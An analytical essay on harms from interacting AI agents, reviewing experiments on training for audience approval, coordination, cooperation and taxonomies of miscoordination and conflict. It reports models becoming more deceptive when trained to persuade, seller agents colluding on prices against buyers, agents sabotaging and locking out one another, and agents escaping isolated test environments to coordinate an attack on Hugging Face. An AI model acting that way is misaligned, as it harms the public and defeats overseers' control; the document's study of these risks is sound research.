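El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether language models become less honest when developers train them to succeed in a market. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks: writing sales pitches, political campaign statements, and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who gave their thoughts on both messages and chose one. In one method, the researchers trained the first model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. They then compared each trained model with its original version on new material, using GPT-4o to flag harmful messages.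 The results for text feedback, as percentages of messages, were:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

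The audience preferred the trained Qwen's message to the original model's in 50.5 percent of comparisons for sales, 53.0 percent for elections and 57.5 percent for social media. For Llama, the figures were 55.9, 54.9 and 52.4 percent. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales messages, choosing them in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent).

The paper's abstract presents these results more dramatically. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from the simpler training method and the second from text feedback. With the simpler method, Llama won 56.3 percent of sales comparisons, and its rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.28 to 2.41 percent. The abstract's election figures likewise pair one model's gain in votes with the other model's increase in harm. The largest figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation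 on social media, comes from the same model and training method as the gain it is paired with, and amounts to about three more false posts per hundred.

As a replacement test, the experiment gives fairly good support to the idea that the training caused the harm. Four of the five harms still increased when Llama replaced Qwen. The exception, Llama's social media disinformation, fell under both training methods, so the choice of model matters too. Success and harm are also only loosely related. Qwen gained almost nothing in sales, yet its misrepresentation rose by about two fifths. The extra training might therefore cause some of the harm regardless of what the audience likes, and training a model on randomly chosen messages would help to check this.

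However, both messages in each training comparison came from the same model, and no rival adjusted its strategy in response, so the experiment does not show several actors harming one another. A monopolist who wanted more persuasive advertisements could use the same procedure. The experiment therefore shows harm caused by optimisation pressure from training, with audience approval as the measure.

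The harm also falls mostly on outsiders. El and Zou note that deception usually harms the public rather than the organisations that use the models. A seller whose model wins 56 percent of comparisons has gained. Better coordination among sellers would not necessarily make their advertisements more honest.

A collective harm to the sellers would require a further step that the experiment did not include. Suppose two sellers split 100 customers evenly, training wins a seller 6 customers from an untrained rival, and it costs the profit from 2 customers. A seller that trains alone earns the profit from 54 customers, and its rival earns the profit from 44. If both train, each earns the profit from 48. Each seller earns more by training, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if neither trained than if both did. The sellers would be in a social dilemma, and their customers would also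 get more misleading advertisements.

### Telling selection from a bad equilibrium

Many harms survive a change of actors without any selection. Anyone who moves to the country with the electric shocks will start taking them, and a new hunter who joins a group that hunts hares will hunt hares too. The walk to the restaurant also continues when members of the group are replaced, although nobody in the group is growing or multiplying. So a harm that returns after the actors change is a reason to look for selection, but not proof of it.

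It helps to run the test in two ways. The first is to replace one actor with a newcomer who can see what the others are doing. The second is to replace everyone at once with people who know nothing of the group's history and have no reason to expect the old behaviour.

| Cause | After replacing one actor | After replacing everyone | Further evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One actor's unusual aims | Ends if that actor leaves | Ends | The same actor does similar harm elsewhere |
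| Coordination failure in the narrow sense | Continues | May end | Actors would switch if they expected the others to |
| Social dilemma | Continues | Returns | Actors defect even when they are sure that the others will cooperate |
| Selection | Continues | Returns once some actors differ | Actors that do more harm grow faster, or others copy them |

The test also needs to specify what counts as part of the role. Suppose a company replaces a misleading sales model with a new one and trains it on the same customer ratings. If the new model becomes misleading too, the harm has survived a change of model, but the training has stayed the same. Replacing the ratings as well would show whether they were responsible.

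Records of past behaviour can separate selection from changes in the actors themselves. Suppose a market's accident rate rises from 1.04 to 2.6 per thousand sales. Careless firms grow from 1 to 20 percent of sales while their accident rate stays at 5 per thousand, and careful firms' rate rises from 1 to 2. The change in conduct alone would have raised the overall rate to 2.03, and the change in market shares alone would have raised it to 1.8. An explanation based only on selection or only on incentives would therefore leave out a large part of the rise.

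A shift in market share toward careless firms does not by itself prove that carelessness helped them grow. They might have a better product and would have grown just as fast with proper safety checks. Comparing careful and careless firms that sell similar products would help to rule this out. The test for copying is whether firms adopted the careless practice after seeing a competitor profit from it.

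The test can also miss selection if the analyst stops watching too soon. In the market where careless firms grow 5 percent faster, suppose a reform cuts their share of sales to 1 percent. Fifty periods later, their share is only about 10 percent, and the accident rate is 1.4 per thousand, less than half what it will be after another 44 periods. Somebody who judged the reform by the accident rate alone might call it a success, but the difference in growth rates would have been visible from the start.

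## Does the harm shrink as the agents become more capable?

Another way to diagnose a harm is to put weaker and stronger agents in the same roles and see whether the harm shrinks. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination, which they define as a failure among agents with the same goal, to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' own objectives work against the outcome people want. If they are right, a developer might reasonably wait for a better model to fix miscoordination, but not to fix conflict.

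The two versions of the job queue show why the forecasts differ. In one, an agent that was the only one flooding the queue would jam it for itself too, so agents that understood the queue and one another better should end up sending slowly. In the other, it would crowd out the rest, and better understanding would only make the case for flooding clearer. Even then, capable agents might stop flooding if they could negotiate and enforce a limit. Hammond and colleagues accept that AI systems could help settle conflicts by finding compromises and monitoring agreements.

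Experiments from 2026 partly test these forecasts, but the results are easy to misread. Agents may be unable to coordinate, or able but unwilling. They may also be copies of one model, which tend to make the same choice whether or not it helps.

### Agents with the same goal

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest support for the forecast about miscoordination in *The Collaboration Tax*. They took 32 puzzles that one agent can usually solve alone, divided the information for each between two copies of a model that could exchange messages, and compared the pair's score with that of a single copy that had all the information. The weakest of the 11 models lost roughly half of their solo score when working in pairs. Stronger models lost less, but even the best lost some.

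Their chart ranks the models by the size of this loss, so the ranking alone doesn't show that capability is the reason. But the three models that lost the most come from three different families, so the cause probably isn't a quirk of one developer's training. Failed pairs often made claims that neither agent's information supported, didn't ask each other for missing facts, or accepted an answer without checking it. Instructions aimed at these mistakes recovered a substantial part of the loss, so the agents had some ability they weren't using.

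Anthropic found a sharper difference between models in a test of group decisions. Four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. In 400 runs per model, most of the group voted for the right option about 85 percent of the time with Claude Mythos 5 and 17 to 36 percent with the other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so the weaker models' difficulty was in sharing the facts and giving them enough weight.

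In shared software projects, the improvement is harder to interpret. *CooperBench* (2026) asked two agents to each add one feature to the same program. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 percent of the time, about half the rate of one agent that added both features. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) attributes single agents' failures to a lack of skill and parallel agents' failures mainly to poor coordination.

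Anthropic tested much larger groups, giving swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. The agents shared a forum and a codebase. An agent proposed a change by opening a pull request, and the change took effect when somebody merged it into the main version. In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Newer models merged most of their pull requests.

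Agents running two of the newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, kept merging most of their changes mostly by working on separate files. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on, which left little to conflict over. Only Sonnet 5 agents kept merging most of their changes while also working on one another's files. Dividing up the work is a good way to coordinate, but it fails when two agents have to change the same thing. The merge rate therefore overstates how much better Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had become at working together. It is also a poor measure of the quality of the games, which were bad whichever model built them.

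### Agents that can help but don't

Agents with a shared goal can also fail because they don't use the ability they have. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested for this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, using ten copies of a model over 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, which were initially spread among the agents. A public directory listed who had what. An agent that sent information kept its own copy, and sending it didn't change the agent's own revenue. Every agent had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue, so no agent had an incentive to refuse a request.

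A simple program completed about 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting each task immediately. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of that total. In one variation, the researchers automated the requests, so the agents mainly had to answer them. In another, they automated the replies, so the agents only had to ask for information and submit their tasks. The last column gives the share of an agent's private notes that mentioned withholding information, bargaining with it or putting its own tasks first.

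| | Normal | Requests automated | Replies automated | Notes about withholding or bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 0% |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 2.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 | 0.1% |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 0.3% |

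OpenAI's o3 did far worse than o3-mini, a smaller and less capable model. Across all eight models, output had almost no correlation (0.16) with general capability, measured by how people rate the models' answers on the site Chatbot Arena. But eight models are too few to tell whether the two are related, because the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8.

The evidence about o3 itself is stronger. It completed 95 percent of the possible tasks when replies were automatic, so it knew how to ask and submit. When it had to answer other agents' requests, its output collapsed, and in its notes it described information as a bargaining chip. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information shared raised its output from 34 tasks to 100, which is hard to explain if it didn't know how to help.

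Yadav and colleagues also attribute o3-mini's failures to unwillingness to share, a doubtful conclusion they draw from its output of only 17 percent when they automated the requests. In the normal version, where it could also have withheld information, o3-mini answered 95 percent of requests and almost never wrote about withholding. The automatic system asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may instead have struggled with the number of messages. It also became worse at submitting tasks that were ready, which doesn't involve sharing information.

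o3's failure counts as miscoordination under Hammond and colleagues' definition if its agents adopted the goal in their instructions. But greater skill at communicating and reasoning would not obviously fix it. Hammond and colleagues' forecast applies best to agents that want to coordinate but don't know how.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) separated ability from willingness on a larger scale by having 25 models play 38 games. In games where players gain by matching their choices, the models' scores were fairly close, between 0.62 and 0.85. The models differed far more in the prisoner's dilemma, which they played for ten rounds with the same payoffs as in the earlier examples (5, 3, 1 and 0). Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 percent.

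Newer models cooperated more in some cases and less in others. Cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3 percent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did.

A low rate of cooperation is not a sign of incompetence either. The models knew that round ten was the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten, which is how a self-interested player with some foresight might behave. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten. That could reflect a commitment to fairness or a failure to think about the ending, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

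### Agents with conflicting goals

When agents coordinate in a way that harms others, their ability to coordinate makes the harm worse. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each paying the same wholesale price and trying to maximise its own profit. In this kind of market, known as Bertrand competition, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so each seller gains by undercutting the others until prices are close to cost. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and used a public price list to match one another's prices to the penny when they didn't. Like the hog farmers, they solved their own problem at the buyers' expense.

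A more serious case occurred in July 2026, outside an experiment on coordination, when agents in OpenAI test environments that were meant to be isolated from one another turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation that counted about 1,200 agents on the board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Less capable agents might not have found one another.

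Conflict between the agents did not get steadily worse as models became more capable. In 120 episodes per model, Anthropic gave three copies of the model four hours to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled, while 98 percent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

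That figure counts only how each episode ended, so it is limited evidence that harm shrinks as capability grows. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then restored the others' access and made peace. Anthropic notes that models better at carrying out tasks can also take forceful action more quickly. Measuring the damage done before each truce would show whether total harm had fallen.

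A truce can also leave some sides worse off. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which version of the program performed best and keep the winner. The agents whose versions lost then abandoned their instructions. The skill that helped these agents end the conflict also helped them bargain for an advantage, as when one agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but would probably favour its own language.

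### Copies of one model

Most of these experiments used several copies of one model, and greater ability may not stop copies from making the same choices. Anthropic found that agents on the same model often do the same thing even when they have many options. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them each created a branch of the shared code and gave it the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on one strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered their rewards.

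A little arithmetic shows when this matters. Suppose two copies each choose between tasks A and B, independently, and each picks A with probability p. They make the same choice with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

The chance of matching is 0.5 if p is 0.5, and 0.82 if p is 0.9. An 82 percent chance is useful if both agents need to work on the same task, but wasteful if they should split up. No value of p makes them split up more than half the time. To split up more often, they need a way to communicate or some difference between them, such as different numbers or roles.

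Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested this with 13 models. Two copies of a model played a single round without communicating, and each knew the other was the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy. Several smaller models, such as Gemma 3 12B, scored above 0 when the players had to make the same choice and below −0.5 when they had to make different choices. Size did not predict which of the smaller models did well.

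The two most capable models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in both kinds of game. Since identical agents with identical information cannot reliably make different choices, the models must have used some difference between the two players' positions. Identical agents can therefore choose differently if they are capable enough to use such a difference, at least in pairs. It is unclear whether this holds in larger groups, because Sinishaw and colleagues left these two models out of the games with four to six agents to save money. Most of the smaller models did much worse in those games.

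Agents that are all the same can also look better at coordinating than they are. Abrahamsson and colleagues describe an experiment by Hayler and colleagues in which leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. A developer who tests a model only with copies of itself could miss failures like the one between the two cars trained on different countries' rules.

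The flooded job queue is a less certain example. The agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and in the worst reported run the queue accepted about one request in 20,500. Anthropic lists this among its failures from conformity, but if the queue is a social dilemma, a group of very different agents would flood it too. Anthropic does not report how the result varied between models, so it is also unclear from this run whether more capable agents would have shown more restraint.

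### Does more intelligence cause more overload?

The title of Johnson (2026), *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, suggests that the harm can grow as agents become more capable. The study used seven agents built on small, old language models with 124 million to 410 million parameters. In each round, every agent either tried to use a resource with room for C of them or held back. An agent scored a point if it tried and there was room, or if it held back and the resource was overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point.

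Johnson compared five populations. In the simplest, each agent in effect tossed a weighted coin and tried to use the resource with probability C/N, where N is the number of agents. The others added learning by trial and error, a mixture of different models, or both. In the most complex, agents could also form groups with others that behaved similarly.

The coin tosses caused the least overload when there was room for fewer than about half the agents, and the mixed populations that learned did best when there was room for more. The size of the difference is easy to check because the coin tosses follow the binomial distribution.

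| | One place for seven agents | Five places for seven agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted coin tosses | 26% of rounds overloaded | 36% |
| Mixed models with learning and groups | 91.5% | close to 0 |

The experiments varied the diversity of the models, whether they learned and whether they formed groups, but not how well an agent reasons. The language models did not reason about the game. They predicted the next number in a list of recent demand, and separate software turned the prediction into a chance of trying for a place. The coin tosses also had an advantage, because they were weighted to make average demand equal to capacity. A fairer conclusion is that when places are scarce, a well-chosen random rule can beat a population that learns by trial and error.

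Johnson also reports that some agents profit while the system fails. With one place, the favoured agents won 84.2 percent of their rounds. But the resource was overloaded in 91.5 percent of rounds, so no agent could have won by using it in more than 8.5 percent of rounds. The favoured agents must therefore have won at least 75.7 percent of rounds by holding back while others overloaded the resource, rather than by capturing it for themselves.

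Johnson cites an experiment with commercial models to show that the problem is not limited to small ones. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), four agents competed for two places. Larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8 percent. Agents deciding by coin toss would have overloaded it in 31.25 percent.

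This comparison does involve more capable models, but Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the two sets of runs may also have differed in the agents' assigned personalities and the amount of added randomness. Such differences can matter more than model size. With three agents and one place, the overload rate was 25 percent when the instructions described every agent as cautious and 89 percent when they described every agent as optimistic.

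The larger models asked too often, so Mori and Johnson's suggestion that capable agents act together because they reason alike cannot be the full explanation. With two places, an overload requires at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5 percent implies an average of at least 2.2 requests per round. Making the requests less synchronised would not have been enough to bring that average down to two.

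### Reading a comparison between models

The forecast that miscoordination will fade fits the evidence for agents that share a goal but lack the skill to pursue it together. It is too optimistic for agents that could help but don't, and for copies that need to behave differently. The forecast about conflict is unsettled, because newer Claude models reached more truces but agents also coordinated in ways that harmed outsiders. Anthropic concludes that greater intelligence does not naturally lead to coordination, even though its newer models did better on several of its tests.

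| Source of the harm | What to expect from more capable agents | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of ability to coordinate | The harm usually shrinks | See whether one agent with all the information avoids it |
| Unwillingness to cooperate | No reliable change | See whether agents help when helping costs them nothing |
| Copies making the same choice | The harm shrinks if they can find a way to take different roles | Replace some copies with other models |
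| A flawed measure | The harm may grow as agents raise their scores further | Record the real goal as well as the score |

The last row is based on the earlier reasoning about Goodhart's law, because none of these experiments compared the harm done by weaker and stronger models optimising the same flawed measure.

Newer models also differ from older ones in more than capability. For example, a developer may have trained them to be more considerate, which could explain some of the truces between Mythos 5 agents. Testing the same model with more time to reason avoids this problem, but in the energy experiment the extra time clearly helped only one of three models.

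Small details of the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Abrahamsson and colleagues gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared storage space that each took to be its own. Two of the agents needed each other's results, but nobody told them that other agents existed. GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries in all 50 runs. When the researchers removed an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, the agents did so in only 1 of 50 runs. Researchers who ran only the second version would have concluded that one of the most capable models available could not coordinate this way.

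## Deciding whether to use one category or two

Suppose several AI agents with separate aims draw on a shared reserve until it is empty. Some writers on AI risk call this miscoordination, while others define the term so that it excludes this case. Understanding what the existing classifications depend on helps in choosing between one category and two.

### Where existing taxonomies put a depleted resource

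Hammond and colleagues call the drained reserve a conflict. They use the word for any outcome in which actors with partly different goals miss a Pareto improvement, and they give the depletion of a natural resource as an example. Conflict in this sense can involve hostility but doesn't require it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) uses the same definition to count crime in a simulated society of agents as conflict. Miscoordination, by contrast, requires agents to want the same outcomes, which excludes two agents that each want a prize only one can win.

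In the GovSim test, 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models sustained the resource in only 54 percent of runs. Hammond and colleagues, who use GovSim as a case study, label it as conflict and add two "risk factors", selection pressures and problems of commitment and trust. In their scheme, failure modes such as conflict depend on the agents' goals, whereas a risk factor can contribute to more than one failure mode.

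In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) set out to build on that taxonomy but moved the boundary between its categories. They define miscoordination as harm that arises when each agent optimises its own assigned metric, and they compare it to a tragedy of the commons. They use "coordination failure" separately for cases where agents with complementary roles, such as a planner and a checker, end up with inconsistent ideas of the task.

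They also sort risks by scale. Micro-level risks typically involve two to five agents, meso-level risks dozens to hundreds, and macro-level risks the whole system. They list miscoordination as a macro-level risk, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite that entry to describe the pattern in their energy experiment, which had only four agents. So the scale of a case evidently doesn't determine its label.

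In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a Gradient Institute report, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) consider agents within a single organisation. Their class of "mixed motive dynamics" covers agents that rationally pursue their own tasks and leave the organisation worse off, as when they exhaust a shared budget. But they say that mixed motives can lead to miscoordination, conflict and collusion, so the class is a source of Hammond and colleagues' three failures, not an alternative to them. They also describe miscoordination as settling into "locally stable but globally suboptimal" behaviour, which fits both hunters who keep hunting hares in a stag hunt and prisoners who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

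*Institutional AI* uses the word in two ways. It first repeats Bisconti and colleagues' broad definition, then turns to Hammond and colleagues' three failure modes and calls miscoordination a "proper failure", in which agents simply miss their objectives. It argues that shared standards can help with miscoordination, while conflict and collusion follow from the nature of agents that maximise their own utility. Someone who classified the drained reserve using the first meaning but chose a remedy using the second would write a communication standard, even though the agents gain by taking too much.

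The contrast with utility maximisation doesn't distinguish the two basic games either, because a hunter who expects the other to chase hares maximises utility by chasing hares too.

The AI Risk Repository, a database based at MIT, separates cases mainly by who is acting. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into domains that may overlap. The "competitive dynamics" category covers AI developers or states that race one another and release unsafe systems. The "multi-agent risks" category, added in April 2025 according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), covers conflict, collusion, selection pressures and several other hazards of interaction. If two companies skip safety checks to beat each other, the case belongs under "competitive dynamics", but it belongs under "multi-agent risks" if the competitors are AI agents, even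 if the payoffs are identical.

A second taxonomy in the repository records whether humans or AI caused a risk, whether it was intentional, and when it occurs. Under this taxonomy, a risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. A fishing crew that foresees the collapse of the stock would therefore count as causing it intentionally, even if the crew would much prefer the stock to survive.

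*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) instead has a category for risks that arise when agents share resources. Applying four of the schemes to three ways of draining a reserve gives the following labels.

| | Hammond and colleagues | Bisconti and colleagues | Reid and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with different owners each take too much | Conflict | Miscoordination | Outside their scope | Multi-agent risks |
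| One company's agents each take too much to meet their own targets | Conflict | Miscoordination | Mixed motive dynamics | Multi-agent risks |
| One company's agents share a goal but have inconsistent plans | Miscoordination | Coordination failure | Deficient theory of mind (a failure to model what others know and intend) | Multi-agent risks |

The schemes also differ over whose loss counts. Hammond and colleagues judge outcomes by the agents' own goals, *Institutional AI* judges them by the agents' total payoff, and Reid and colleagues judge them by what the organisation wanted. Suppose two agents, A and B, can reach only two outcomes. The first gives each agent 3, and the second gives A 8 and B 1. If they settle on the first, there is no conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, because moving to the second would hurt B. By total payoff, they have fallen short, with 6 instead of 9. The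 two measures would agree if A could transfer 3 to B in return for moving, because A would then get 5 and B would get 4, which is more than either gets from the first outcome.

### The argument for one category

Supporters of a single label can say that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are alike in the most important respect, because in both all the actors could have done better together. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason this way, grouping cases in which a better outcome is feasible but the agents' incentives, information or means of coordination do not support it.

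One advantage of this label is that analysts can often apply it before anyone has measured the payoffs. We can say that the agents in Anthropic's flooded job queue would probably all have done better by slowing down, without knowing how much one agent would gain if it alone flooded the queue.

A second argument is that repetition, or a contract backed by deposits, can turn a dilemma into a stag hunt. If two firms could have signed such a contract and didn't, it seems natural to say that they failed to coordinate.

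Two firms that don't sign a contract are in a coordination failure in the narrow sense if the contract takes effect only when both have signed, because neither gains by signing alone and both prefer the outcome where both sign. But the decision to cooperate without a contract is still a dilemma, and the firms can choose to sign only if somebody can hold the deposits and detect betrayal. Calling both decisions coordination failures makes it easy to overlook whether anyone can do that.

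A third argument is that "optimisation pressure" adds nothing to an account of incentives. This was true of Pigou's two roads, where the potential function only restated each driver's wish for a shorter journey. But the term is useful when it leads to a different prediction, as it did for the two fish farmers who copied whoever earned more. An analyst who looked only at their profits would have wrongly predicted that their filters would stay on.

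The single label also fits poorly when the harm falls on outsiders, since it covers a price cartel only if the analyst counts the customers as participants. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* offers a more neutral name for situations in which interacting agents "are compelled to produce outcomes against their own interests". But that definition also leaves out the customers, and "compelled" suits the prisoner's dilemma better than the stag hunt, where only doubt stops the hunters from cooperating. "Collective harm" covers all of these cases without implying a cause.

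### The argument for two categories

The case for a second category starts with the fact that a prisoner's dilemma played once has only one equilibrium. The players therefore have no better equilibrium to coordinate on, and an agreement to cooperate won't hold unless something enforces it.

Selection gives another reason to use two categories, because it can work without anybody choosing the result or changing their behaviour. Careless firms can take over a market while every careful firm stays careful. It would be odd to say the careful firms failed to coordinate if none of them had a different choice to make.

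Agreements can come under the same pressure. Suppose firms with 90 percent of a market agree to keep their safety checks, and firms outside the agreement grow 5 percent faster per period. The outsiders will have half the market after

ln 9 / ln 1.05 ≈ 45 periods,

although nobody has broken the agreement. Inside it, firms that find undetectable ways to cheat will also grow faster, so the remaining violations become harder to catch.

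However, an agreement can change which firms grow. If members can impose a charge that cuts outsiders' sales by 5 percent each period, the outsiders' relative growth factor becomes 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, and they slowly lose market share. So coordination can still address a harm when selection is at work, but the agreement has to affect newcomers and outsiders as well as the firms that signed it.

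The larger problem with two categories is that many ordinary dilemmas fit neither. For example, the owners of fish farms on a lake might never change, copy nobody and foresee that they will pollute it. Each owner would disconnect their filter even if the others kept theirs connected, so this is not a coordination failure in the narrow sense. There is also no training or selection to supply optimisation pressure. We could call each owner's search for profit optimisation pressure, but the second category would then cover every rational choice, including those in the first.

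Some cases fit both categories, such as the stag hunters who copied whoever ate best until nobody hunted stag. The categories overlap because whether something is a coordination failure depends on whether a better outcome would last, while whether it is a product of optimisation pressure depends on what drives behaviour.

Harm can also come from interaction without a coordination failure or optimisation pressure. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. The rewriters had no conflicting interests, and no training or selection rewarded them for losing facts. Hammond and colleagues classify this experiment under information asymmetries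 and network effects and assign it no failure mode.

They reach a similar view of Manheim's approach, which explains multi-agent failures through over-optimisation. They judge that it helps with some of the risk factors but cannot neatly capture all of them. That is a good reason not to use "optimisation pressure" as the name for all the harms that are not coordination failures.

### Asking two questions

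A third option is to not choose between the categories and instead ask two questions about each case. The first, about the form of the failure, is whether a better outcome would have lasted once the actors reached it. The second, about its cause, is what pushed behaviour towards the harmful outcome.

| | No training or selection found | Training or selection found |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination failure in the narrow sense | Citizens who keep giving themselves electric shocks because they expect others to enforce the rule | Two cars trained on different countries' driving rules |
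| Social dilemma | Fish farmers who foresee the pollution | A population in which defectors have more offspring |
| Neither form of failure | News articles that lose facts as a model rewrites them | A model that becomes more misleading as its developer trains it to win over an audience |

Hammond and colleagues' labels support this arrangement. They label a case of each failure mode as involving selection pressures, which for them include training: the two cars (miscoordination), the shared resources in GovSim (conflict) and pricing algorithms at German petrol stations (collusion). We therefore can't infer which failure selection produced just from knowing that it was present. They also list cases of conflict without selection pressures, such as military escalation.

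Slattery and colleagues likewise keep causes and domains in separate taxonomies, so that users can classify a risk both ways. But their causal taxonomy is not enough to answer the second question here. It records that an AI system caused a harm after deployment, but not whether training, selection or the system's incentives led it to do so.

An agent might escape its isolated test environment because an attacker manipulated it or because it made a mistake with a tool. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies such cases by root cause instead of surface behaviour, since the cause can matter even when the behaviour looks the same.

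One objection to the two questions is that form and cause are hard to separate. The term "social dilemma" already includes an explanation, that self-interest leads the actors away from the better outcome. Definitions of conflict also differ on whether they include a cause. Hammond and colleagues' report defines conflict as agents with different goals failing to cooperate, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the work, describes it as failure to cooperate "due to differing goals". Stag hunters who fail to cooperate because they lack trust fit the first definition but not the second.

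The overlap causes few problems if the analyst uses each question to predict the effect of a change. To answer the question about form, the analyst predicts what would happen if the actors moved to the better outcome. To answer the one about cause, the analyst predicts what would happen if somebody removed the training, the selection or the incentive. The answers differ for the farmers who copied each other, but for the fish farmers incentives answer both questions, and the second adds nothing.

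A scheme that allows both labels can still be wrong, because either label can be false on its own. "Optimisation pressure" would be the wrong label if the cars still blocked the ambulance as often after training on the same country's rules, since the conflicting training would then not be the cause. If one driver could clear a path whatever the other did, there would be no failure to match their moves, and "coordination failure" would be wrong.

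### What a useful classification has to do

Two analysts should usually reach the same answer from the same evidence. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent users of their taxonomies would agree. The best evidence that analysts can agree on the form question is the high agreement between the two readers of the *GT-HarmBench* scenarios, but those scenarios stated the payoffs, which real reports seldom do.

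High agreement can also be misleading. Suppose one broad label covers 90 percent of cases. Two analysts who assigned it at random at that rate would still agree

0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent

of the time, so 85 percent agreement would be little better than guessing. Asking two questions has the opposite problem. If analysts agree 85 percent of the time on each, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on both answers only 72 percent of the time.

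Two examples from Reid and colleagues show where disagreement is likely. In one, a retailer's forecasting agent predicts a 300 percent surge in demand for retro games consoles. A stock agent places huge orders while a pricing agent raises prices by 250 percent, and the consoles don't sell. Reid and colleagues attribute this to a deficient theory of mind. In the other, one agent tries to keep products available while another tries to avoid tying up cash in stock. The agent protecting cash requires approval for orders above $10,000, so the other splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Reid and colleagues classify this example under mixed motive dynamics.

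In both stories, the agents pursue their own targets and the company loses money, so an analyst could easily give them the same label. It helps to ask whether an agent would have acted differently if it had known the other's plans. The stock agent would probably have ordered fewer consoles if it had known about the price rise. The agent that split its orders did so because it already knew what the other was doing.

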